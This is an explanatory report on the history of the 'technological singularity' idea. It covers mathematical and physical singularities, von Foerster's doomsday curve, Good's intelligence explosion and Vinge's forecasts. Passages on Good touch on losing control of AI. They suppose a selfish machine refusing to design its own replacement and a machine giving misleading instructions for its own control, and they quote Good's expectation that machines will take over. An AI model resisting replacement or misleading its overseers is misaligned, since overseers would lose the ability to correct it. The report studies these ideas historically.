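# The technological singularity as a metaphor and as a forecast of loss of control

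## What singularities and event horizons are in mathematics and physics

The technological singularity is a predicted change driven by accelerating technology or by machines more intelligent than people. Some authors mean a change after which human affairs as we know them could not continue, while others mean one whose aftermath nobody today can foresee. Some expect it within decades, some hold that it has already begun, and many doubt that it will come at all.

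This report covers what writers borrowed from mathematics and physics when they applied the word "singularity" to technology, and whether they forecast a loss of control, a state in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems and have no clear way to regain that power. The borrowing is hard to judge without knowing what the word already meant in those fields. Mathematicians use it for a point at which a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. Physicists use it for a breakdown of spacetime, the four-dimensional union of space and time. Popular writers often confuse that breakdown with the event horizon of a black hole.

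### Growth that becomes infinite on a date

In everyday speech "exponential" means little more than "fast". In mathematics it means growth in proportion to present size. If x is the quantity, t the time and k a constant, then

dx/dt = kx

where dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. Three times as many bacteria produce new bacteria three times as fast. The solution is x = x₀e^(kt), with x₀ the starting size, and its doubling time is always the same, about 0.69/k, whether x is small or enormous. Put any date into the formula, however distant, and a finite number comes out. An exponential curve therefore has no singularity. It has no special moment of take-off either, since any stretch of it, suitably rescaled, looks like any other.

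Hyperbolic growth needs a stronger feedback, in which the rate depends on the square of the present size:

dx/dt = kx²

Some models of world population have this form. More people means more inventors, whose inventions let the same land feed more people, so that growth per head itself rises with the number of heads. Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1/x = k(T − t), or

x = 1/(k(T − t))

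Here T is a fixed date that depends only on k and the starting size. As t approaches T, the denominator shrinks towards zero and x passes every finite bound. At T, which is called a finite-time singularity, the formula divides by zero and has no value.

A small example shows how the two curves differ. Suppose a quantity starts at 1 and doubles in 2 years, then in 1 year, then in 6 months, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years. Each term closes half of the remaining gap to 4, so the sum approaches 4 without exceeding it, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The curve is x = 4/(4 − t), which is hyperbolic growth with k = ¼ and T = 4. The table compares it with an exponential curve that doubles every two years.

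| Size reached | Exponential: time needed | Hyperbolic: time left before year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 years | 2 years |
| 4 | 4 years | 1 year |
| 8 | 6 years | 6 months |
| about a thousand | 20 years | 1.4 days |
| about a million | 40 years | 2 minutes |
| about a billion | 60 years | 0.12 seconds |

Shrinking doubling times do not by themselves make x infinite at a finite date. Suppose successive doublings take two years divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, which gives 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months. Then x would outgrow every exponential, but the total time, 2 × (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …) years, increases without limit, so x stays finite at every date. To predict a finite-time singularity, a forecaster therefore needs evidence of how quickly the doubling times shrink, not only evidence that growth is accelerating.

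No real quantity can follow the hyperbola all the way to T. The Earth has room for only so many people or machines, and the mechanism behind the equation would fail long before that room ran out. In the example, the thirtieth doubling would have to finish in about an eighth of a second, which is too short to invent anything or build a factory. So even a curve that fits centuries of data must stop fitting before T. Growth may level off, as on the S-shaped logistic curve, where it slows as the quantity nears a ceiling. It may continue more slowly without any ceiling, or the quantity may collapse. The formula can't be used to predict which of these will happen. After T it gives negative values, such as x = −4 at year 5 in the example, which are meaningless for a number of inventors.

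The infinity can still be a useful sign of trouble. In a simple model of a queue at a counter, the average wait is inversely proportional to the clerk's spare capacity, so it becomes infinite when customers arrive as fast as the clerk can serve them. No customer waits for ever, but the queue stops having a stable average length.

### Poles, essential singularities and continuation

The function 1/(T − t) has a relatively mild kind of singularity at t = T, called a pole. Mathematicians classify singularities by letting the variable range over the complex numbers, which can be pictured as points on a plane, so that t can approach T from many directions. As t approaches a pole from any direction, the size of the function grows without bound. Multiplying the function by (T − t), or by a higher power of it for a steeper pole, removes the singularity.

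An essential singularity cannot be fixed in this way. The standard example is e^(1/z) at z = 0. At z = 0.1 the function is about 22,000, and it grows to infinity as z approaches zero from that side. At z = −0.1 it is about 0.00005, and it shrinks to zero as z approaches from that side. Along a path at right angles to both, the value keeps moving around a circle and never approaches a limit. Émile Picard proved that in any neighbourhood of an essential singularity, however small, the function takes every complex value, with at most one exception, infinitely often, so knowing that z is near the point gives almost no information about the function's value. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam used the phrase "essential singularity" in 1958, when he reported a conversation with John von Neumann about technology.

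Mathematicians can often extend a function past a singularity. The series 1 + x + x² + x³ + … adds up to 2 at x = ½ but has no finite sum at x = 2. Wherever the series has a sum, it equals 1/(1 − x), which is defined everywhere except at x = 1, where it has a kind of singularity called a pole. This expression is the analytic continuation of the series, meaning that it extends the function beyond the region where the series defines it. An analytic function's values on a small region determine its continuation along any given path, and a path through the complex plane can go around the pole to reach the other side.

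Dates lie on a line that includes T, so a historian cannot go around T as one can go around a singularity in the complex plane. Extending a formula past a singularity also does not guarantee that it still describes the quantity being counted. In the same series, the continuation equals −1 at x = 2, although every term of the original sum is positive.

### The singularity in a black hole

Physicists took decades to learn to distinguish infinities caused by a choice of coordinates from real singularities in spacetime. In 1916 Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of the equations of general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. It describes the field around a spherical mass, and in its usual form one term becomes infinite at a certain distance from the centre. This distance, the Schwarzschild radius, is about three kilometres for the mass of the Sun and a little under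 a centimetre for that of the Earth. Physicists called the place the "Schwarzschild singularity". The Belgian cosmologist Georges Lemaître then proved that a change of coordinates removes the infinity, and he called the singularity fictitious. Longitude is similarly undefined at the North Pole, although the Earth's surface is normal there. Senovilla and Garfinkle (2014), in *The 1965 Penrose singularity theorem*, find it mysterious that the confusion lasted almost forty years after Lemaître's proof.

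Once the false singularity is removed, one can extend the solution inward past the Schwarzschild radius, much as one continues a function beyond its original domain. But the exterior does not determine the interior. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the same exterior can be extended analytically to a spacetime with a "bridge" to an otherwise disconnected part of the universe, or joined to the interior of an ordinary massive ball.

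In the black-hole case, one infinity remains at the centre whatever coordinates are used. The curvature of spacetime grows without bound there, and so does the tidal force, which is the difference in gravity between one end of a body and the other. According to Senovilla and Garfinkle, Einstein and most of his contemporaries dismissed such results, believing either that the infinity came from the perfect symmetry of the idealised star or that some physical process would stop matter from collapsing that far.

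In 1965, Roger Penrose showed that a collapsing star need not be perfectly round to form a singularity. His argument starts from a closed trapped surface, a closed surface around which gravity is so strong that even light sent outwards converges. If such a surface exists, energy is never negative, and cause and effect are well behaved, then some paths of light or of freely falling particles cannot continue indefinitely. *100 Years of General Relativity* (2015) describes such a path as reaching an edge of spacetime after a finite time. Penrose received half of the 2020 Nobel Prize in Physics for the discovery. Nobel Prize Outreach's *Roger Penrose* describes the singularity as a place where all known laws of nature break down.

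The usual criterion for a gravitational singularity is an incomplete path, on which a traveller would run out of spacetime after a finite time by her own watch. "Place" is a loose word for this, because if the path ended at a point in spacetime, she could pass through that point and go on, and the path would not be incomplete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, physicists have no agreed strict definition of a singularity. They also disagree about what a singularity means. Some accept it as a real feature of the universe. Many take it as evidence that general relativity fails under such conditions, and hope that a quantum theory of gravity will replace the infinite values with finite ones. On the second view, the infinity in a black hole, like the one in the population curve, marks where a formula stops being useful and something it does not describe happens instead.

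### The event horizon

Wolfgang Rindler introduced the term "event horizon" in cosmology, to describe model universes rather than collapsed stars. His paper *Visual Horizons in World Models* (1956) defined a horizon as "a frontier between things observable and things unobservable". In some expanding universes, distant regions recede so fast that their light will never reach the observer. As *The Cosmic Horizon* (2007) restates it, the event horizon separates the events an observer has seen or will eventually see from those the observer will never see.

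David Finkelstein showed in 1958 that the Schwarzschild radius is a boundary that influences can cross in only one direction. John Wheeler usually gets the credit for the name "black hole", which he used in a lecture on 29 December 1967 and in print the next year. Herdeiro and Lemos (2018), in *The black hole fifty years after*, trace the name to the physicist Robert Dicke, who compared collapsed stars to the Black Hole of Calcutta, a notorious prison, in about 1960. The journalist Ann Ewing had used it in print by January 1964. Ulam's 1958 report predates all these uses of the name.

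A black hole's event horizon is a surface that matter and light can cross inwards but not outwards, so no signal from inside reaches anyone outside. A distant observer who watches a traveller fall in never sees her cross it. If she carries a flashing lamp, the flashes arrive further and further apart, and redder, until they are too faint to detect. If the hole is small, tidal forces tear the traveller apart before she reaches the horizon. But the tidal force at the horizon is inversely proportional to the square of the hole's mass, so at a very large hole, such as the one of about four million solar masses at the centre of the Milky Way, she would not notice the crossing. Her watch would seem to her to tick normally, and she could still receive light from outside.

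According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no set of strictly local measurements, however precise, can locate an event horizon, because its position depends on the whole future of the spacetime, including what falls in later. Physicists who want a boundary that observers could detect have had to define other ones, such as the "trapping horizon" that Sean Hayward proposed in 1994.

A physicist who stays outside an event horizon can calculate what will happen to the traveller an hour after she crosses it, though nobody outside will ever see it happen. The theory used for that calculation breaks down at the singularity. Horizons and singularities can also occur separately. An expanding universe of the type that Willem de Sitter described has an event horizon but no singularity. The equations of general relativity also allow "naked" singularities, which no horizon hides, although most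 physicists suspect that they do not occur in nature. When the inventor Ray Kurzweil later compared the technological singularity to an event horizon, he was therefore drawing on a different piece of physics from a writer who has the centre of the black hole in mind.

### Prediction, return and control

Writers on technology use the word "singularity" to make at least three claims: that prediction fails, that the change cannot be undone, and that people lose control. The first has a fair precedent in the singularities of mathematics and physics. The second describes an event horizon rather than a singularity. The third has no real counterpart in either. A traveller inside a black hole cannot steer away from the singularity, because moving towards it is as unavoidable as moving forward in time, but no one else has gained control of her path. The forecast about AI, by contrast, concerns a relation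 between people and the systems they have built.

The claims are also independent of one another. When a strong chess program plays an amateur on a laptop, the program will predictably win, but hardly anyone can predict its moves, since a person who could do that reliably would play as well as the program. The amateur can still take back a move or close the laptop, so the game remains reversible and under control even though its details are unpredictable.

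Suppose a chess player, under tournament rules, announces that he will give up his queen, and then does. The loss is foreseeable and entirely his own decision, but he cannot take it back. Or suppose a program enters an online tournament, playing from a list of openings that everybody has read, on a server that nobody can access anymore. Its moves are predictable, and the organisers can annul every result afterwards, but they cannot correct the program or stop it.

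Showing that nobody can predict events after some date does not show that people will have lost control by then. A writer who holds that everything beyond the singularity is unforeseeable has no basis for forecasting that people will lose control there or that they will keep it, and can say only that neither is ruled out. Forecasting a loss of control means claiming to foresee at least that outcome, as the amateur's friends foresee that he will lose without knowing any of the moves.

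## Von Neumann, von Foerster and Good, 1955 to 1965

The first known use of "singularity" for the course of technology comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who worked on quantum theory, game theory and electronic computers. His last post was on the United States Atomic Energy Commission, and he died in February 1957 at 53. His friend Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote the obituary for the American Mathematical Society. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) combines a survey of von Neumann's theorems with personal memories, and one of those memories is the sentence that made the article famous among writers on the singularity.

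### One sentence in an obituary

Ulam recalls his friend von Neumann worrying in conversation that civilisation might stop prizing abstract science, because "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future". He then describes one conversation before moving on to von Neumann's sense of humour. It centred on the "ever accelerating progress of technology" and on changes in "the mode of human life". Both seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could no longer go on in their familiar form.

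Ulam reports nothing else about the conversation and does not date it. He summarises this remark without the quotation marks he uses for the one about the human mind, so the phrase "essential singularity" may be von Neumann's or his own. The only cause he names for the singularity is technology in general, and the sentence does not mention intelligent machines. Three pages later he describes von Neumann's work on computing, automata and the nervous system, but he never connects it with the singularity.

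In complex analysis, knowing that a point is close to an essential singularity reveals almost nothing about the function's value there, and there is some evidence that Ulam had this technical sense in mind. On the next page he writes that von Neumann's vast knowledge of history shaped his forecasts "by inducing a sort of analytic continuation", another term from complex analysis. The draft that Ulam sent to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer in December 1957, which survives in the file of letters from Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958), has "analytic prolongation" instead. Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word, but Ulam still changed the phrase to the standard English term, which suggests that he meant it mathematically. The sentence about the singularity is the same in both versions.

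By Ulam's account, von Neumann forecast by extending history much as mathematicians extend a function, starting from a past he knew down to the anecdotes in Gibbon. No continuation can give a function a value at an essential singularity, not even an infinite one. On the mathematical reading, then, the claim is about prediction, and the singularity is the point where von Neumann's own method of forecasting would stop working.

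Ulam never states that this is what he meant. His sentence is about human affairs, which could not continue as we know them, not about forecasters. The words "essential singularity" may not be technical, since "essential" can mean fundamental and a "singularity" can be any unique event. Even in their mathematical sense, they give little basis for a forecast. The function e^(1/(T − t)) starts again from almost zero just after T, which could be read as a prediction of collapse, but nothing suggests that Ulam read it that way.

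Ulam wrote that von Neumann's guesses about the events leading to the Second World War, and about the war itself, were mostly "amazingly correct". After 1945, von Neumann wrongly thought that another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate. Ulam suspected that game theory had given him too rational a view of history.

### "Can We Survive Technology?"

Von Neumann published his own view in "Can We Survive Technology?", a 1955 essay for the magazine *Fortune*. He argued that new technology had worked on an ever larger scale since the industrial revolution, and that countries had coped by spreading its effects over more territory. By the 1950s the effects of the most powerful inventions reached around the Earth, so there was no more territory to spread into. The world was still divided into states too small and too unstable to manage those effects. He expected this crisis of space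 to grow well beyond anything familiar by 1980.

Nuclear weapons were the obvious case, but von Neumann also discussed cheap nuclear energy and automation. His most striking example was the climate. He thought that carbon dioxide from coal and oil might already have warmed the world slightly, and that people would soon be able to alter the climate on purpose, for instance by spreading dark material over polar ice to absorb more sunlight. A state that did this would also change its neighbours' weather. Von Neumann believed that such powers would bind the affairs of nations together more tightly than the threat of war had.

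Von Neumann did not think anyone could hold technology back. He argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to permit one and forbid the other, and that secrecy fails because discoveries in one field soon turn up in the next. A general ban would go against the whole outlook of the age, and people would agree to it only after the disasters it was supposed to prevent. He thought safety could only be relative, and that it would depend on good day-to-day judgement and require patience, flexibility and intelligence. He declined to offer a fuller plan because large technical changes transform politics in ways nobody can work out beforehand, and most early guesses about them are wrong. He took hope from the fact that mankind had come through comparable tests before.

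The essay therefore contains a version of the unpredictability claim, limited to politics. It also expresses a worry about control, but the danger comes from people who have acquired more power than their institutions can handle, not from machines that act against them. The conversation with Ulam plausibly covered the same ground, though nobody can show that it did. If it did, the existing system of states could not continue past the "essential singularity", but human affairs would go on under some other arrangement.

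### The doomsday equation

Two years after Ulam's article, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), a paper in the journal *Science*, gave a formula and a date for a singularity. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born researcher at the University of Illinois who worked in cybernetics, the study of feedback and control. The paper starts from the usual model of animal populations, in which growth per head falls as numbers rise and the animals compete for food. This model produces the logistic curve, which fits populations of fruit flies in milk bottles.

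The authors suggested that the opposite might hold for creatures that can communicate. Borrowing from game theory, they described competing animals as players in a game against one another. People can form coalitions, until the whole population is in effect one player whose opponent is nature. A bigger coalition may play better, so that growth per head rises with numbers:

dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k)

Here N is the population, and a₀ and k are constants fitted to the data. If k is 1, the equation describes hyperbolic growth. The solution is N = K/(t₀ − t)^k, where K is another constant and t₀ is the date at which N becomes infinite. The paper calls that date "doomsday".

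They collected 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, after throwing out any that looked copied from one another. They then chose the constants that made the squared errors as small as possible:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

The estimates typically differ from this curve by 7 per cent. The exponent was 0.990 ± 0.009, so the best fit to two thousand years of data was very nearly a pure hyperbola. The paper refers to the "interesting singularity" at its end. This is a finite-time singularity in the mathematical sense, without the ambiguity of Ulam's phrase.

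Von Foerster and his colleagues clearly had fun with the forecast. Their estimate of doomsday had a margin of error of five and a half years, but the paper's title names a day, Friday 13 November 2026. Von Foerster's birthday was 13 November, according to the University of Illinois Alumni Association's *Ingenious* (2020). They calculated that Charlemagne, with the formula and the evidence of his time, could have predicted the date to within 300 years, and Napoleon to within 30. They also ran the curve backwards to a population of one, "Adam", about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

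The paper made a serious argument despite its jokes. Pessimists of the time feared that population would outgrow the food supply, while optimists trusted technology to keep up. Von Foerster and his colleagues held that two millennia of data favoured the optimists, since technology had kept pace with population through several revolutions in how people lived. They concluded that people's descendants would not starve: "They will be squeezed to death." They proposed that people keep the population at a chosen level with a "peoplo-stat", modelled on the thermostat. In practice this meant cutting the average family to slightly more than two children. The paper extended a trend to an absurd conclusion to persuade people to take control, not to forecast that they would lose it. Its subtitle says that the population will approach infinity *if* it grows as before. The Science News headline, *Humanity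 to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960), left out that condition.

The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates of what happened.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth by the formula | Actual yearly growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 3.0 billion | 3.3 billion | 1.6% | about 2.1% |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion | 1.9% | about 1.8% |
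| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion | 3.7% | about 1.3% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.8 billion | 14% | about 1% |

Accounts of when the equation failed seem to conflict. Futility Closet's *No Vacancy* (2007) has it on track until 1973, whereas the mathematician Brad Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that the population was still ahead of the equation in 1994. The growth rates explain the difference. In the 1960s the population grew faster than the equation required and built up a lead of several hundred million people. Its growth rate then fell while the equation's kept rising, and the equation's rate overtook it in the mid-1970s. A singularity had become very unlikely by then, but population totals alone would not have shown this for about another twenty years, when the lead ran out.

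The forecast is too high even allowing for its margin of error. If doomsday moves to the latest date in that margin, in 2032, and the other constants stay the same, the formula still gives about 15 billion people for 2020. With the original date, it gives 1.7 trillion for early October 2026, five weeks before doomsday, when the actual number is about 8.3 billion.

Population growth stopped following the curve because people had fewer children. The average woman had about five children in the early 1960s and has between two and two and a half now. Birth rates fell as fewer children died young, more girls went to school, contraception became easier to get and people moved to cities. Some governments pushed birth rates down, in China and India by force, but they fell in most other places too. The average family is now close to the size that von Foerster and colleagues called for, although the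 peoplo-stat they proposed was never built.

Technology kept improving, but better technology no longer led to more people. Alexander (2019) argues in *1960* that this cancelled an approaching singularity, because fewer new people meant fewer new researchers. He adds that AI might restore the loop by letting money buy research directly. Economists have since examined whether economic output shows the same hyperbolic pattern. The failure of the 1960 curve is a warning to anyone who fits another. The curve had matched the data for a hundred generations, and the forecast extended it by only 4 per cent beyond the last observation. It was still wrong within one generation, because the fit could not show that the mechanism behind it was about to change.

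### Good's ultraintelligent machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had broken German codes alongside Alan Turing during the war, introduced the idea that machines would drive the acceleration. His forerunners included the Marquis de Condorcet, whom Mahendra Prasad credits with a mathematical model of an intelligence explosion in the eighteenth century, and John W. Campbell, who wrote the story "The Last Evolution" (1932). Turing also expected machines to overtake people. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes him as telling an audience in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control".

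Good worked towards his argument over several years. In a lecture at IBM in December 1958, published as *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he discussed early artificial neural networks and proposed that a system learns if it uses experience to improve its procedure for reaching some aim. It can also learn at a higher level, by improving how it improves the procedure, and so on upwards. In the same report, he already described machines designing better machines until an "explosion" follows. He thought that the outcome could be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

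Good (1962) describes the steps in plain terms in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay for a general audience. The hard part would be to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, many times the money would buy the equivalent of a human baby, and a small percentage more would buy a baby Newton. People would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. If it turned out to be selfish and refused to design its own replacement, they could let it enlarge itself instead. Good guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

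The version that everyone cites is Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, which grew out of talks that he gave in 1962 and 1963. He defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The argument takes only a few lines, and can be laid out as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine surpasses every human being at every intellectual activity.
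2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
4. The better machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow that left human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

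The third step follows from the definition, but the fourth needs further argument. If people designed the first ultraintelligent machine, a better designer than any person can presumably improve on it, unless people had already found the best possible design. But even an endless series of improvements can add up to a limited gain. Suppose that the first machine designs one twice as capable, a gain of 100 per cent, and that the gain then halves with each generation, to 50 per cent, 25, 12.5 and so on. The machines keep improving but never become five times as capable as the first. An explosion requires that each new generation's greater skill at design make up for the greater difficulty of the next improvement. Good gave no reason to expect this and wrote only that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats the passage as the basic argument for a singularity,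 and philosophers have since tried to supply what it leaves out.

Good did defend the assumption that the step from human to superhuman intelligence would be cheap. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had objected that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains "by the usual method". Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it fairly probable that the same machine could be made ultraintelligent for twice the cost, and then the comparison with making a human brain would no longer hold. In a note to the 1962 essay, he had considered why evolution had not produced much cleverer people if a larger brain was all it took. He suggested that very large brains might run into problems of organisation and become unbalanced, as some businesses and countries do. He found it easier to believe that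 the limits were bodily ones that a machine would not share, such as the weight of head that a person can carry without becoming top-heavy.

None of this involves a mathematical singularity. If every generation of machines took the same time to design and brought the same percentage gain, growth would be only exponential. Good explained in 1962 that by "explosive" he meant "far faster than has ever occurred before in any science", which is a comparison with the past and sets no date at which a formula breaks down. He did not use the word "singularity" either. Vernor Vinge, who drew on both Ulam and Good in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), brought the word and the argument together.

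Good claimed that much of what followed an ultraintelligent machine would be unforeseeable. According to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century, and he expected the explosion to transform society "in an unimaginable way". The century ended without such a machine. He guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", but machines would design the later ones, and he asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

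### The proviso

People who quote the passage often leave out the condition at the end of the argument. In the line of thought that leads from Good to later writers on the singularity, that condition is the first statement of the control problem: how people can keep directing a machine more intelligent than they are. Turing had treated the loss of control as something to expect, whereas Good treated it as uncertain. In Good's paper, the benefit of building such a machine depends on whether people keep control of it.

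Good hints that people would learn how to control the machine from the machine itself. But a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control is already doing what people want, so it would have to be docile first, and the paper's brief remark does not explain what would make it so. People would also have to judge the instructions, even though the machine would by definition be cleverer than they are, and a machine that was not docile could give instructions that looked just as good. Good had been more relaxed in 1962. He wanted the machines "properly 'motivated'", and thought that in the end there should be only one, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built their own, he thought the two machines would probably hold a summit conference and decide to merge.

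Good gave his reason for wanting to go ahead regardless in the paper's opening sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." The documentary filmmaker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, connects this with the nuclear arms race and with Good's memory of early computers helping to defeat Germany. Good wrote that the machines would create social problems, but might solve them along with those "created by microbes and men". So in 1965 he saw the danger of losing control but judged the danger of doing without the machine to be greater.

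Good seems to have reversed that judgement. In 1998 a computing society gave him an award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant, and printed part of it. In it Good recalls his opening sentence and suspects that "survival" should now read "extinction". He believes that "because of international competition, we cannot prevent the machines from taking over", and calls people lemmings. The public evidence is Barrat's transcription, and Barrat had reason to welcome the find because he also thinks an intelligence explosion would end badly. But he quotes Good directly, and Pendleton had told him about the change of mind before she looked for the papers.

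Good's view of governments had changed by the time he wrote the note, though he gave no new argument about how fast machines would improve. In 1962 he had imagined the American and Russian machines joining together on their own initiative. By 1998 he thought that rivalry between countries would keep anyone from stopping. Von Neumann had made a similar complaint in 1955, that the world was too divided to manage its own inventions, but he trusted people to cope, however imperfectly, while Good, at 82, forecast that they would lose control.

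## Vinge's singularity, 1983 to 1993

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024) joined Ulam's word to Good's argument. He was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University and, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor*, had published science fiction since 1965. He came to the subject through a problem in writing fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain is linked directly to a computer. When he later tried a story about a human being with a similar advantage, the magazine editor John W. Campbell rejected it, saying that neither Vinge nor anyone else could write it.

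### The centre of a black hole

Vinge first used the word in print in January 1983, in an opinion column for the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". *When Vernor Vinge Coined the Technological Singularity*, by the blogger Socrates (2012), reproduces the page. Vinge predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. History would then reach a transition that he compared to "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole" (quoted in doc.surf's *technological singularity*), after which the world would pass beyond human understanding.

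The gravitational singularity is at the centre of a black hole. The event horizon is much further out, about 12 million kilometres from the centre for the black hole in the middle of the Milky Way. Vinge wanted an image for a place where calculation fails, so the singularity was the right part of the black hole to choose, although later writers often applied the label "event horizon" to his view.

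In *Omni*, Vinge complained as a novelist that he could no longer write a realistic story set more than a century ahead unless a nuclear war held technology back in the meantime. His comparison to a singularity has no bearing on loss of control.

His novel *Marooned in Realtime* (1986) gets around the problem with "bobbles", spherical fields inside which time stops, which people use to travel one way into the future. Travellers who come out after a certain point in the twenty-third century find the Earth empty. A few hundred of them gather fifty million years later and argue about what happened to everyone else, a question the book never settles. One blames alien invaders and another thinks humanity destroyed itself. Tunç Blumenthal, who left later than the others, remembers people joined so closely to their machines, and improving so quickly, that he suspects they became something greater.

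Vinge had claimed in *Omni* that nobody could foresee what would come after the singularity. The characters in the novel live after it and have a whole planet to examine, but they still cannot explain it, because ordinary human minds cannot understand it. Nor can they tell whether the people who disappeared went extinct or transcended. If Blumenthal is right, no machine took control from anybody, since the superhuman beings were the travellers' friends and relations.

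### Four routes and a range of dates

Vinge turned the idea into a forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium at the end of March 1993. The abstract gives people thirty years to acquire the means of creating superhuman intelligence, and continues: "Shortly after, the human era will be ended." Vinge lists four ways in which it could happen:

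1. Engineers build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a superhuman entity.
3. The connection between people and computers becomes so intimate that the users themselves count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Only the first route leads to the kind of machine Good had described. On the other three, people are at least part of the superhuman intelligence, which makes it harder to say who would lose control to whom.

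Vinge based his dates on computer hardware, which had improved at a steady rate for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising results within thirty years for the past thirty years, so Vinge gave a specific range, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In comments he added to the essay in 2003, reprinted with it in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still considered this range reasonable. The hardware trend supports the early end of the range better than the late end. It indicates when computers might match the raw power of a brain, but Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, and he had no trend for estimating how long the software would take.

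Vinge argues for acceleration by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt, but often no faster than natural selection allows, because a species can test a new design only by living with it and surviving or dying out. People can test designs in their heads, which Vinge says lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. An engineer can reject a bad wing design on paper in an afternoon, while natural selection would need many generations of birds. He thinks minds that ran such simulations much faster than people do would be as far beyond people as people are beyond other animals, and would create still more intelligent minds in even less time.

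The analogy makes one large increase in speed plausible, but it does not show that the increases would continue. Vinge writes only that he sees no reason why they should not, so, like Good with his "unquestionably", he gives no argument for this step. A simulation can replace a trial only if the simulator already knows enough about the world, and learning more often requires experiments that cannot be rushed.

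In September 1998, the economist Robin Hanson organised a debate on these claims. He invited 34 people to comment, 13 did so, and Vinge replied to them, according to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. In a message headed *Singularity*, Hanson himself objected to Vinge's timing. He thought most people would grant that minds might change beyond recognition over a billion years, but he found no analysis to support Vinge's expectation that this would happen within a few years of the first superhuman AI.

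Other critics objected that the word "singularity" suggests a quantity going to infinity. Vinge agreed that this was the word's greatest weakness, and said he had never meant that. In 1993 he had called the runaway "exponential", and an exponential curve has no singularity. He explained that he had taken the term from general relativity, and ultimately from mathematics, to mean a place where a smooth, simple model fails and something more complicated has to replace it.

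### The wall across the future

The 1993 paper follows the same idea, defining the singularity as "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". As evidence that people were already approaching this point, Vinge cited the experience of writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out in detail what technology could do. They could once put superhuman beings millions of years in the future. Now they felt "an opaque wall across the future", because their most careful extrapolations soon led to something unknowable. Even an empire confined to the solar system now seemed too advanced for human characters.

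The wall is evidence about what novelists can write. A novelist needs characters whose thoughts readers can follow, and Campbell may well have been right that nobody can write the inner life of a superhuman mind. But a forecaster doesn't need to describe that inner life. An astronomer who detected a fleet of alien ships slowing down as it approached the Earth could predict its arrival without knowing what the crew was thinking.

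Vinge's 1993 paper uses two physical images, an avalanche when he discusses control and a shock wave. It does not mention the black hole of 1983 or an event horizon. Vinge writes that radical ideas had once taken decades to become commonplace but now took about eighteen months, so that the singularity "moves closer as we accelerate through the critical speed", like the shock in a compressible flow. When a blunt object moves through air faster than sound, the pressure waves it makes cannot run far ahead of it. They pile up in a thin front where pressure and temperature jump, and this front moves closer to the object's nose as the object speeds up.

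This picture captures surprise well, since the air in front of the shock is undisturbed until the shock arrives, but it captures unpredictability poorly. In the simplest equations of gas flow, the shock is a sudden break where smooth solutions fail. Engineers still routinely calculate the state of the air behind it from the state of the air in front, because mass, momentum and energy are conserved across it. Vinge would need some reason to think that nothing comparable carries over from human affairs to what follows them.

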